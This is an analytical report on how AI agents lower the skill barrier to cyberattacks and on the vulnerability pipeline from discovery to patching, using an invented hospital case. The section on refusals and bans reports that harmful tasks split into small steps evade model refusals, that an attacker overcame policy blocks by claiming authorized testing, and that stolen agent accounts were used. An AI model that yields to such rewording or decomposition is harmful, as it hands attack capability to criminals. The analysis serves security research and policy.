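In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, and the computing for all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. People mostly stepped in only when a process hung.

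| | Trial with people | Study of agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Five 2025 models, as chatbots | Two models available in April 2026, as agents |
| Who carried out the attack | Participants | The agent |
| Comparison | Participants without AI | Results of the earlier participants |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished, with eight hours to try | Each solved in under an hour |

The two results are compatible because the trial measured how far people get with advice from a 2025 chatbot, while the later study measured what a 2026 agent does almost by itself. The tasks were the same, but RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the difference in results. A new trial could separate the two effects by giving one group of novices Opus 4.6 as a chatbot and another group the same model as an agent.

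Better models probably account for much of it. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* reports tests by the security firm Forescout in which 55% of earlier models failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% failed at developing exploits. All of the 2026 models completed the research tasks, and half built a simple exploit on their own. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, also completed a harder exploit task. Forescout found that some public models no longer need elaborate prompting to do this, which fits RAND's experience.

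The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had still described fully autonomous attacks as limited. According to TechInformed, its reasons included agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they were doing, and failing to recover from simple errors without a person. The hung processes in RAND's study look like what remains of these failures, at least on challenges that take an agent less than an hour.

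Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do what most people in the trial could not. They also think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". But no novices took part in the second study. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could tell when a process had hung, while a novice might wait all night for it to finish.

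That objection seems fairly minor, since typing a plain request takes little skill and a chatbot can help with the installation. A bigger uncertainty is how closely the challenges resemble real targets. The systems were vulnerable by design and nobody was defending them, so the result applies best to a novice who already knows of a weak system that nobody is watching. The invented hospital is such a system during its 55-day exposure window.

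RAND also saw one model build on progress that another had made on the same target, which saved time and money. The total of under $20 may therefore be slightly lower than the cost of starting from scratch every time. Similarly, if a small organization removes an intruder but misses something the intruder installed, the next attacker's agent could use it to skip part of the work.

### A large contest and two small studies

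Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a three-day online capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. Of the AI teams, 87 (72.5%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams.

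| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Extra speed of AI teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

Experienced teams gained most in speed. AI's effect on how many challenges teams solved was largest when weaker teams were included. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, so the strongest people didn't need an agent to solve them all.

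The figure of 3.2 makes the advantage look larger than a simple comparison would. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' rate for each challenge, then averaged the 36 ratios. As an illustration, suppose a contest has two challenges. AI teams solve the first 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, a ratio of 2. For the second, the rates are 2% and 0.25%, a ratio of 8. The average ratio is 5, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. In the real contest, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges on average and human-only teams solved 16%.

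How AI affected the speed of weaker teams is unclear. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average, which contradicts Hack The Box's 43%. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got caught in unproductive loops. This is plausible, because people need some idea of what an agent should be doing to notice that it is stuck. RAND's point estimates suggest the opposite, that novices gained more speed than technical people. Both comparisons leave out everyone who didn't finish, so neither is a good basis for predicting a novice's speed.

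Self-selection is a more serious weakness of the contest. Teams chose whether to register as AI teams or human-only teams, and a team that knows how to connect an agent to a contest's servers is probably better than average. If so, some of the AI teams' lead would have existed without AI.

*The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 contest. Of the 54 teams that had registered an agent account, 33 finished in the top 100. Strong teams had evidently adopted agents first, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents caused their high rankings.

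The sample of elite teams is also much smaller than it looks. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each group, it compared six AI teams with 48 human-only ones. Even the weakest teams are a poor proxy for the teenager, since they had signed up for a hacking contest. Hack The Box also sells training, so it benefits from the message that companies need both AI and skilled people.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, uses eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically try, each divided into smaller steps. In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code that models from mid-2025 had written and the rest with only the internet.

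Novices with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than novices without it (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. A second analysis calculated an effect for each task and then combined them. In that analysis, a random novice with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outdoing a random novice without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The confidence interval runs from 46% to 72%, so this analysis alone doesn't show that the code helped.

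The effect is probably real but modest, and getting one step further doesn't complete an attack. Che and colleagues also compared participants who had worked both with and without the code. Those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had it. Part of that gain may be luck, since people who do unusually badly once tend to do better the next time, with or without help. But RAND's trial and NeuroGrid also found that weaker participants gained more new successes, so luck is less likely to explain all of it.

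There is even less evidence about novices who use agents, as opposed to chatbots or ready-made code. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) compares a single student, who used an open-source agent framework on CTF puzzles, with 29 people who had tried the same puzzles. The student was also one of the two researchers and had about six years of experience running computer systems. The researchers found that the agent made it easier to get started, much as RAND found with chatbots, but one person's experience can't show how common this is.

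### Skills that an attacker still needs

In all of these studies, someone else chose the target, and nobody had to make money from a captured string. A criminal has to choose a target, make money from the attack, and avoid arrest.

Choosing a target may be the smallest of these problems for a novice who doesn't care who the victim is. Skill helps mainly with finding victims who will pay a lot or reaching a particular victim with decent defenses.

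Skilled attackers can also build better tools around a model. The Next Web reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in Booz Allen's tests, 67 points behind Claude Mythos. When Booz Allen added a harness, which is software that connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 rivaled Mythos. Writing a good harness takes expertise, but once one person shares theirs, novices can download it the way script kiddies have always obtained their tools.

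Attackers have more trouble staying hidden from defenders when somebody is watching, and GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at this than its predecessor. Attackers also need to hide their identity from the police, but Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes one who asked the agent doing the hacking to edit a resume with the attacker's full name on it.

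The logs from that case contain no sign that the attacker made any money, although the agents eventually listed ways to do so. A novice with such a list would still need to know how to negotiate a ransom and launder the proceeds, but could instead sell the access to more experienced criminals. If access to the hospital sold for, say, $1,000, agent attempts that cost $50 each would be profitable if more than one in 20 succeeded. With the $20,000 payoff assumed earlier, the threshold would be one in 400. Novices who can't collect a ransom therefore have less to gain, but they could still profit from attacking very weak targets.

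Trouble getting paid also doesn't deter attackers who aren't after money. A bored teenager who wipes the hospital's records earns nothing, but the wards still have to work on paper.

Among people who already misuse AI, technical skill seems to matter less than it did. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored the danger posed by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Technical skill correlated weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. However, Claude graded skill from the accounts' prompts and tool use, and the sample includes only people Anthropic caught, which may leave out the most skilled attackers.

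### Refusals, bans and open-weight models

Even if novices no longer need skill to carry out attacks, limited access to good models might still stop them. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) found that every leading US provider it tested now restricts autonomous attacks through model refusals, request screening, or a requirement that customers get special authorization.

Refusals slowed the people in RAND's trial, but persistent users often get around them. Che and colleagues tested ten models and found that the models rarely refused a harmful task when it was given as a series of small steps, even when they recognized the danger in a separate evaluation. The attacker who got into 14 companies met ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions and overcame most of them by rewording the request, usually claiming that the work was an authorized security test.

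It is hard to make models stricter without also turning away people who really are doing authorized tests. The researchers who analyzed those sessions argue that broader refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can switch to less restricted models. Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited requests in real time, such as requests to develop ransomware, and sends security professionals through its verification program. That should stop more novices than refusals alone, but defenders have to apply for access, and the hospital's one IT employee, who isn't a security professional, may never get around to applying.

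A person whose account is banned can simply come back with a different one. The same attacker was running a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer and had several other stolen copies in storage. Banning the accounts linked to those copies would also have cut off their owners. Bans still slow attackers down, and investigating an account before banning it can reveal who is using it.

Refusals and bans do little to stop attackers from using open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the attack tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its maker can't switch off their copies. A hosting company can still drop a customer who rents computing power to run the model, but the customer can look for another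 host.

The remaining protection is that open models lag a few months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short, narrow security tasks as Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges. GLM-5.2 has hardly any safeguards, and it was free to download within months of the trial in which almost nobody finished the harder challenges.

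But RAND's challenges were chains of several steps, and open models do worse on long attacks. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated company network. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Schneier on Security is therefore wrong that small open models are already "just as good" as the leading closed ones. But the essay's prediction that safeguards on closed models won't hold in the long term depends only on open models continuing to improve, because an attacker looking for an unpatched hospital doesn't need the best model available.

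## From a reported flaw to a working fix

The hospital can't install a patch until the image library's maintainers release one. In the invented case, they received the researcher's report on March 10 and released a patch on April 6, 27 days later. Agents can now do a good part of the work between report and patch, but a maintainer still has to make several of the decisions.

### Inside those 27 days

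Projects usually take security reports through a private channel so that criminals can't read them. A maintainer reads each one, checks whether it repeats an earlier report, and tries to reproduce the problem. Agents speed up reproduction, especially when the report comes with a file and exact steps. But reading the reports may now take longer. Stenberg, lead developer of the open-source data transfer program curl, complains that every AI-written report now runs to hundreds of lines.

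Severity is harder to delegate because it depends on what the project promises to protect. A crash that an outsider's file can cause is a vulnerability, but the same crash is usually an ordinary bug if only the administrator can cause it, by changing a setting. Experienced maintainers change their minds about such cases. Stenberg's weekly letter, *Daniel's week*, reported on April 18, 2026 that curl's team had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for its next release and then decided it was "just a bug."

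Agents tend to overrate the severity of the flaws they find. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers have some reason to play down flaws in their own code, but they also know how people use it.

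An agent can draft a repair in minutes. Maintainers then have to decide whether it removes the cause and whether it breaks any of the many programs that rely on the library. After that, they choose a release date, write an advisory and request a CVE. They often release several fixes together, so a finished repair may sit for weeks. By April 11, 2026, curl had confirmed a flaw that it was holding for its April 29 release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of that date.

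Suppose the report sat unopened for four of the 27 days, and the maintainers then spent two days reproducing the crash, three assessing its severity, four writing the patch, seven reviewing it and seven waiting for the release. An agent that reproduced the crash and wrote the patch instantly would save six days, and the library would ship its fix on March 31. Those six days matter if a criminal is about to find the flaw independently.

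### More than 100,000 entries

The load on maintainers doing this work has grown greatly within a year. The number of CVEs for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for all of 2025. The table combines monthly totals from Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) with the number of flaws Microsoft fixed in its monthly releases. The Microsoft counts for April to July come from WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), and those for later months come from Krebs's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026).

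| Month (2026) | All CVEs published | Flaws in Microsoft's monthly release |
|---|---|---|
| April | 5,649 | 169 |
| May | 6,824 | 118 |
| June | 7,815 | 208 |
| July | 9,756 | 622 |
| October | 17,001 | more than 1,400 |
| November | 17,223 | 1,093 |

Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in July 2026, up from about 100 a month a year earlier. That was a record until the fall, though *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (Krebs, 2026) puts the count for the same release at 570. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI-aided discovery. In June, the incident-response association FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), but the actual total passed that in September.

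These numbers measure how many flaws people find and report, not how much danger they are in. One flaw can get several entries and another none, and some new entries are for old flaws. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compared the more than 48,000 CVEs of 2025 with a commercial database and concluded that at least 4,000 were not distinct vulnerabilities. The same database also holds over 116,000 flaws, from all years, that never got a CVE. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerability data, the count also grew because more organizations can now issue CVEs.

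Many entries also describe flaws that are little use to an attacker on their own. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let an attacker gain higher privileges on a machine, which typically requires some existing access to it. Microsoft knew of attacks using one of the 1,093.

Severity ratings don't settle how dangerous the increase in reported flaws is. Trend Micro (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the count has grown, but in Epoch AI's data that share rose from 8.3% in 2025 to 10.7% in the first 11 months of 2026. The two sources presumably use different periods or different raters.

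Counts of exploited flaws are more informative. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025, but only 21 that Microsoft marked as exploited, compared with 23 the year before. Greig's *Google* (2026) reports that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities across all software in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about two-thirds more exploited vulnerabilities than 2025, while the number of CVEs has more than doubled. So attackers are using more flaws than before, but a smaller share of those published.

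Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports that FIRST found only about 7% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were either known to have been exploited or had an estimated chance of exploitation above 10%. A team that could pick out the dangerous flaws would therefore have far less to do. The number of flaws that teams need to treat as urgent had stayed nearly flat.

This is encouraging, but such estimates rely on how attackers behaved before they had agents. Satnam Narang, an engineer at the security firm Tenable, makes the same criticism of Microsoft's ratings of how likely flaws are to be exploited. Mythos Preview built demonstration exploits for 13 of 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, though criminals may have no use for most of them.

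Small organizations also get less help sorting flaws than they used to. NIST adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries in its public database. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have given priority to flaws in the KEV catalog, in software the federal government uses, and in critical software. The hospital's one IT employee may now find that the entry for an obscure imaging product has no severity score.

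### False reports and valid ones

Curl faced two very different problems a few months apart in 2026. The first, in January, was security reports fabricated by AI tools. Curl had paid rewards for security reports since April 2019 and stopped on January 31. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called this "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting."

The condition for a profitable attack, p × V > C, also explains why rewards attract false reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a reward is $500, a project accepts one AI-written report in 200, and each report costs the sender $1 to produce. Two hundred reports then cost $200 and earn $500. If a maintainer spends an hour on each, the project loses 200 hours while the sender makes $300. Ending the reward brings V close to zero, though a credited discovery may still help the sender's résumé.

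Curl also moved its reports from HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programs, to the code-hosting site GitHub. The move was a mistake, according to Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026), and curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without paying bounties.

By spring, false reports had almost stopped, but the total number of reports kept rising. In a May post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. Their quality was higher than ever. Stenberg was working the longest hours yet, enough to cause worry at home. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who only wanted money, but better models probably did more to improve the reports.

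A maintainer can close a false report and forget it, while a valid one creates work that lasts until the release. Most of curl's better reports describe real bugs that don't threaten security, but someone still has to assess each one. In the week before April 11, the project received seven reports and confirmed one as a vulnerability. Anthropic's opt-in scanning service later produced similar results. By November, the project had decided that 19 of the service's 34 published reports on curl were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still waiting, according to VulnCheck.

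HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, ran into the second problem. HackerOne stopped taking new submissions as the gap widened between what researchers found and what maintainers could repair, Atkinson writes. Suspending rewards gives maintainers a rest, but it doesn't repair anything or change criminals' reasons to look for flaws. Paying for accepted repairs would put the money where labor is scarcer. Anthropic made a similar point in June, when it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the fixes.

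### What automated repair achieves

The US military research agency DARPA ran a contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, to test whether software could find and repair flaws without people. In the August 2025 final, seven autonomous systems searched more than 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted flaws. DARPA announced that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Atkinson reports that they found 54 of 63, or 86%. The two figures probably differ because they use different totals, since 54 is 77% of 70.

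Either way, the systems repaired about four in five of the planted flaws they found. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. The average cost was about $152 per completed task. Four in five is a high repair rate for 2025, although Atkinson reads these results as proof that AI systems find more flaws than they can repair even under ideal conditions. The gap between finding and repairing flaws is bigger outside the contest, where a patch needs a maintainer's approval as well as a passing score.

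Companies that repair their own code have moved fast. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its scanning and repair tool for businesses, had used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. According to the same Anthropic update, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

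Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to who does the fixing. A business can change its own code as soon as its staff agree, while an outsider's report usually has to wait for a volunteer. This fits what the software company Chainguard reports in The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Chainguard says its Athena project has taken in more than 40,000 findings and produced over 2,000 patches, and that the delays came from responsible disclosure, never from writing fixes. The company sells secured software, and it doesn't say in the article how many of the patches were correct.

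#### How much of Glasswing's output maintainers have fixed

By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 flaws, or 12% of those Anthropic had reported to them, across 680 projects. VulnCheck calculates a rate under 1% by dividing the 217 fixes it found in Anthropic's public ledger by all 37,966 findings. This isn't a fair measure of repair because maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the findings as every crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The ledger also withholds a finding's details until its disclosure period ends, which may be why it shows fewer fixes than the dashboard.

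VulnCheck's claim that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months has the same weakness. The dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over roughly that time. Still, 12% is low. False alarms don't explain it, because outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports, so they probably knew about most of the unpatched flaws.

#### A patch that passes its tests

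Automated checks usually test a patch by rerunning the original attack and the project's existing tests, as BountyBench does, but a wrong patch can pass both.

In the image library, suppose the unchecked number is the width of the image, and the program multiplies width by height to decide how much memory to reserve. The researcher's file has an absurd width. An agent adds a line that rejects any width above 10,000, the file no longer crashes the program, and every test passes. But an image that is 9,000 wide and has an absurd height still causes the crash, because the agent limited one number when the problem was the product of two. The patch is also too strict in another way. A hospital laboratory that scans tissue samples at 40,000 pixels across can no longer open its own images, and no test caught this because no volunteer had ever added an image that large. (The numbers are illustrative.)

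Most of Claude Fable 5's working repairs weren't secure under Endor Labs' stricter test, which suggests that such patches are common. A second agent can help by attacking the repaired program in new ways as well as with the original file. It is less likely to discover the laboratory's problem, because it can't tell from the code that tissue scanners exist.

A faulty patch can leave people worse off than no patch. It gives attackers a hint about where to look, while everyone who installed it believes they are safe.

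### Keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready

The 90-day convention assumes that a flaw stays secret while maintainers work on it. Few outsiders can see a repair to closed software before its release, but open-source projects do much of their work in public, so the corrected lines may appear online days before the release that contains them. People used to miss such clues because reading every change to thousands of projects was too tedious, but an agent can read them all.

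InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that agents can turn public clues like these into working exploits, which makes disclosure embargoes less effective. Suppose a maintainer of the image library adds the two-line repair to the public code on April 2, four days before the release. A criminal uses an agent to find the new check, work out what was missing and produce an exploit by April 3. Time to exploit, measured from disclosure on April 6, falls from five days to minus three. The hospital's exposure window grows from 55 days to 63, and the technology company, which was not exposed in the original case, is now exposed for five days.

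Once a fix is released, anyone can study it, even in closed software. *The November 2026 Security Update Review* (Childs, 2026) attributes that month's small number of zero-days to AI being better at working backward from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed software. Google's researchers likewise attribute much of the rise in exploitation to flaws that already had patches.

Projects can respond by keeping repairs in a private copy of the code until release day, or by releasing within hours of the repair. A private copy limits how many volunteers can review the change, and a quick release leaves less time to discover that the repair has broken something, such as the ability to open tissue scans. Both approaches make a faulty patch like the one described above more likely, so projects have to trade one risk against the other.

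Chainguard's first batch of about 50 disclosures consists entirely of flaws that maintainers had already fixed in the newest version of their software, sometimes years earlier, without filing a CVE. Security scanners that rely on CVEs won't warn people still running the old version, but an attacker can compare the two versions to see what changed.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check claims about AI, which was Schneier's complaint about Glasswing. Anthropic partly addresses this with a ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a short string computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. This proves when Anthropic recorded the finding, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

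### Whether flaws run out

Today's flood of reports is a one-time cleanup if software contains a limited number of flaws, but otherwise maintainers will face this load every year. Whether flaws are limited also determines if defenders can reach the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve where more searching by both sides helps defenders.

If different people keep finding the same flaws, they are probably running out of flaws to find. Such overlap seems to have been low before AI agents. The 2017 RAND study that estimated how long it takes to build an exploit also estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed only about 6% of a private stock of zero-days within a year.

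There is less evidence on how often agents find flaws that others also find. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them, which is a minimum because thousands of findings were still secret. Roughly 1,650 of the ledger's 7,349 entries, more than a fifth, are labeled duplicates. Anthropic uses that label for findings that repeat another of its own, though VulnCheck takes it as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. The same family of models therefore often finds the same flaws again, so attackers and defenders who use similar models may find the same flaws more often than people did.

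In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of the operating system OpenBSD and found that reports of flaws in its oldest code declined over time. The decline seemed to support the idea of a limited supply of flaws, but it showed only that people were finding fewer with the methods they had. Mythos Preview was a better method, and it later found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years.

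The same thing happened within months at Arizona State University, WeLiveSecurity reports. Yan Shoshitaishvili and a group of undergraduates used older GPT models to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and found around 300. Mythos had reportedly found 479. The team gave its models a better workflow and found about 600, then trained them on the properties of past vulnerabilities and found about 1,000. So when a search turns up fewer flaws, the tool may have reached its limit while others remain in the code. The team could no longer report the flaws fast enough, because a proper report includes a proposed fix.

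Curl offers better evidence that at least serious flaws can become rare. According to Stenberg's May post, quoted by Willison, the project had published no high-severity CVE since October 2023, despite receiving more than one report a day. But curl is unusually well maintained, and few projects have had a developer like Stenberg reading reports for hours every day.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. Suppose they add n a year and maintainers repair a fraction f of the existing stock each year. The stock settles where additions equal repairs:

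$$\text{stock} = \frac{n}{f}.$$

As an illustration, if programmers add 100 flaws a year and maintainers repair 10% of the stock of unrepaired flaws each year, the stock stays at 1,000. If agents help maintainers repair 50% a year, it falls toward 200. But if agents also help programmers write five times as much code with as many flaws per line, programmers add 500 flaws a year and the stock goes back to 1,000. Only repairs reduce the stock, so finding half the flaws and fixing 12% of those would remove only 6% of it a year, less than the original 10%.

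AI-written code could also contain fewer flaws per line. Tony Anscombe, who wrote WeLiveSecurity's article, hopes that developers will use agents to remove flaws before release and that discoveries will peak and then decline, though he admits this may be misplaced optimism. His hope is plausible for companies that already test their code carefully, but someone who lets an agent write an internal tool over a weekend is unlikely to pay for a second agent to test it for flaws.

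In the illustrative case without extra code, repairs would jump from 100 a year to 500, then fall to 300, 200 and 150 on their way back to 100. A successful cleanup would therefore produce a surge followed by a decline. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs in November that the surge of AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to news reports that Hendrix and Faler compiled. Microsoft's November release was smaller than October's, and total CVEs rose by only 1% that month after rising 14% in October.

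Two months of data are too few to tell. CVEs are dated by when they are published, so the total could also level off because maintainers and the people who issue CVEs can't work any faster. December had 3,291 new entries by the fifth, ahead of November's average pace.

Fixing every flaw in current code would still leave much of the software that organizations run unrepaired. Chainguard found that a large share of the flaws its models report affect only old versions, because those are the versions people have installed. Maintainers usually refuse to repair old versions and tell users to upgrade. That is reasonable advice for a technology company, but the hospital's records program may work only with the old version of the image library. The hospital would then have no patch to install until the program's maker rebuilds the program.

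## From a released patch to a protected machine

Suppose the maker of the hospital's records program does rebuild it with the repaired image library. Installing the update may take less than an hour, but in the invented case the hospital stayed vulnerable until June 5, 60 days after the library's maintainers released their patch. The table uses illustrative numbers to show one way those days could have passed.

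| Dates | Reason for the wait | Days | Work by the hospital's IT employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 6 to April 27 | The program's maker rebuilds and tests its product | 21 | None |
| April 27 to May 4 | The employee hasn't noticed the update | 7 | A few minutes |
| May 4 to May 15 | The employee is too busy to finish testing it | 11 | 4 hours |
| May 15 to June 5 | The hospital allows updates only on the first Friday night of the month | 21 | 2 hours |

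The employee spent about six hours on the update over two months. An agent that noticed it at once and tested it within two days would have had it ready for the May 1 maintenance night, cutting the exposure window from 55 days to 20. An agent that took a week for the same steps would have missed May 1, and the window would have stayed at 55 days.

### Why installation takes so long

Nobody installs a patch for software they don't know they have. Equifax's staff started patching promptly in 2017 but missed one forgotten web application. A larger staff would have helped only if someone had looked for that application.

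Updates also break things, because every organization runs its own combination of programs and no software maker can test an update with all of them. A large company tests updates on copies of its important systems. The hospital has one spare computer, which isn't connected to the scanners and laboratory machines that the real system exchanges data with, so its test can miss the problems that matter most.

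Many updates interrupt service, so organizations restrict them to certain hours. If those hours come once a month, an update that is ready at a random moment waits about 15 days on average. The hospital could allow updates every week, but then the wards would lose access to their records more often. A second server that takes over during updates would prevent these interruptions, but the hospital would have to pay for it.

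Some old equipment no longer gets patches. A medical scanner can outlast its maker's support for its software, and the hospital then has to replace the scanner or isolate it from the rest of the network.

Fear of outages also delays patching. If an update takes down the hospital's records system, staff quickly learn who installed it, but nobody notices when an update prevents a break-in. An employee may therefore have good reason to put off an update even when the delay is bad for the hospital.

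Many organizations don't aim to install updates quickly. Most businesses in the British government survey had no policy of installing them within two weeks, and those with a policy may not always follow it. Murphy and Stone add that many companies haven't automated key processes, so even urgent steps wait for a person.

### What Verizon and Qualys count

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, using cases from law enforcement, incident-response firms and others. The table gives figures from the report's 2026 edition, as reported in CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026).

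| Verizon's measure | Year before | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability | 20% | 31% |
| KEV vulnerabilities that organizations fully remediated | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to full remediation | 32 days | 43 days |
| KEV vulnerabilities that the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

The data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-aided discovery, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes. So agents can't be the main reason for the decline. The 31% is a share of the breaches in which Verizon knew how the attackers got in, and it can rise because other methods became less common. Still, exploitation was the leading method for the first time in the report's 19-year history, overtaking stolen passwords, which had always come first.

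Organizations may have fixed about as many flaws as before, even though they had more to patch. A remediation rate of 38% on 11 flaws and a rate of 26% on 16 flaws both come to about four fully fixed flaws for the median organization. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share.

The 43-day median probably makes organizations look faster than they are, because it presumably covers only the flaws they finished fixing. If they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, more than half had no completion date, and a median that included them all couldn't be as short as 43 days.

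One of the figures from Qualys, a security firm that contributed patching records to Verizon's study, looks much better. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at nine days.

The two medians differ mostly in what they count. Each record in Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) is one flaw on one machine, called an instance, while Verizon measures how long an organization takes to fix a flaw on all its machines. Suppose a company has 100 machines with the same flaw and patches the fiftieth on day 9 and the last on day 43. The median time per machine is nine days, but the full fix takes 43. In 2017, Equifax would have done well on Qualys' measure and very badly on Verizon's.

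Patch latency starts when the patch comes out, so neither number measures it. If a scanner first detects the flaw on a machine three weeks after the patch's release and staff close it nine days later, patch latency is 30 days. The nine-day median presumably also leaves out instances that nobody has closed yet.

Survival analysis avoids that last problem because it keeps unpatched machines in the data. It follows every instance from the day CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog and counts how many remain open each week. The 2025 figures and the 2024 instance count and share come from Abbasi, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

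| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of KEV vulnerabilities | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Share still open at day 28 | 27% | 35% |
| Instances still open at day 28 | about 80 million | 184 million |
| Instances closed by day 28 | about 216 million | about 343 million |

Qualys's customers closed about 59% more instances by day 28 than the year before, but the number of instances grew by 78%. A final 9%, or about 47 million instances, had no near-term prospect of a fix. The hospital's machines probably aren't counted here, since the data cover only organizations that run a scanner.

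### Volume, labor or process

Higher volume explains more than half of the increase in the backlog. If the share of instances still open at day 28 had stayed at 27%, the 2025 backlog would have been about 142 million instances. Volume therefore accounts for 62 million of the 104 million increase, and the higher share still open accounts for the other 42 million.

The growth in volume is partly due to how it was measured, though. Qualys attributes the increase in closed records both to more vulnerabilities and to broader coverage of organizations, and each new customer brings its own staff to patch the machines it adds. Verizon's increase from 11 to 16 flaws, or 45%, is probably a better guide to how much the load on a typical organization grew. New customers could also have made the share look worse if they patch more slowly than old ones.

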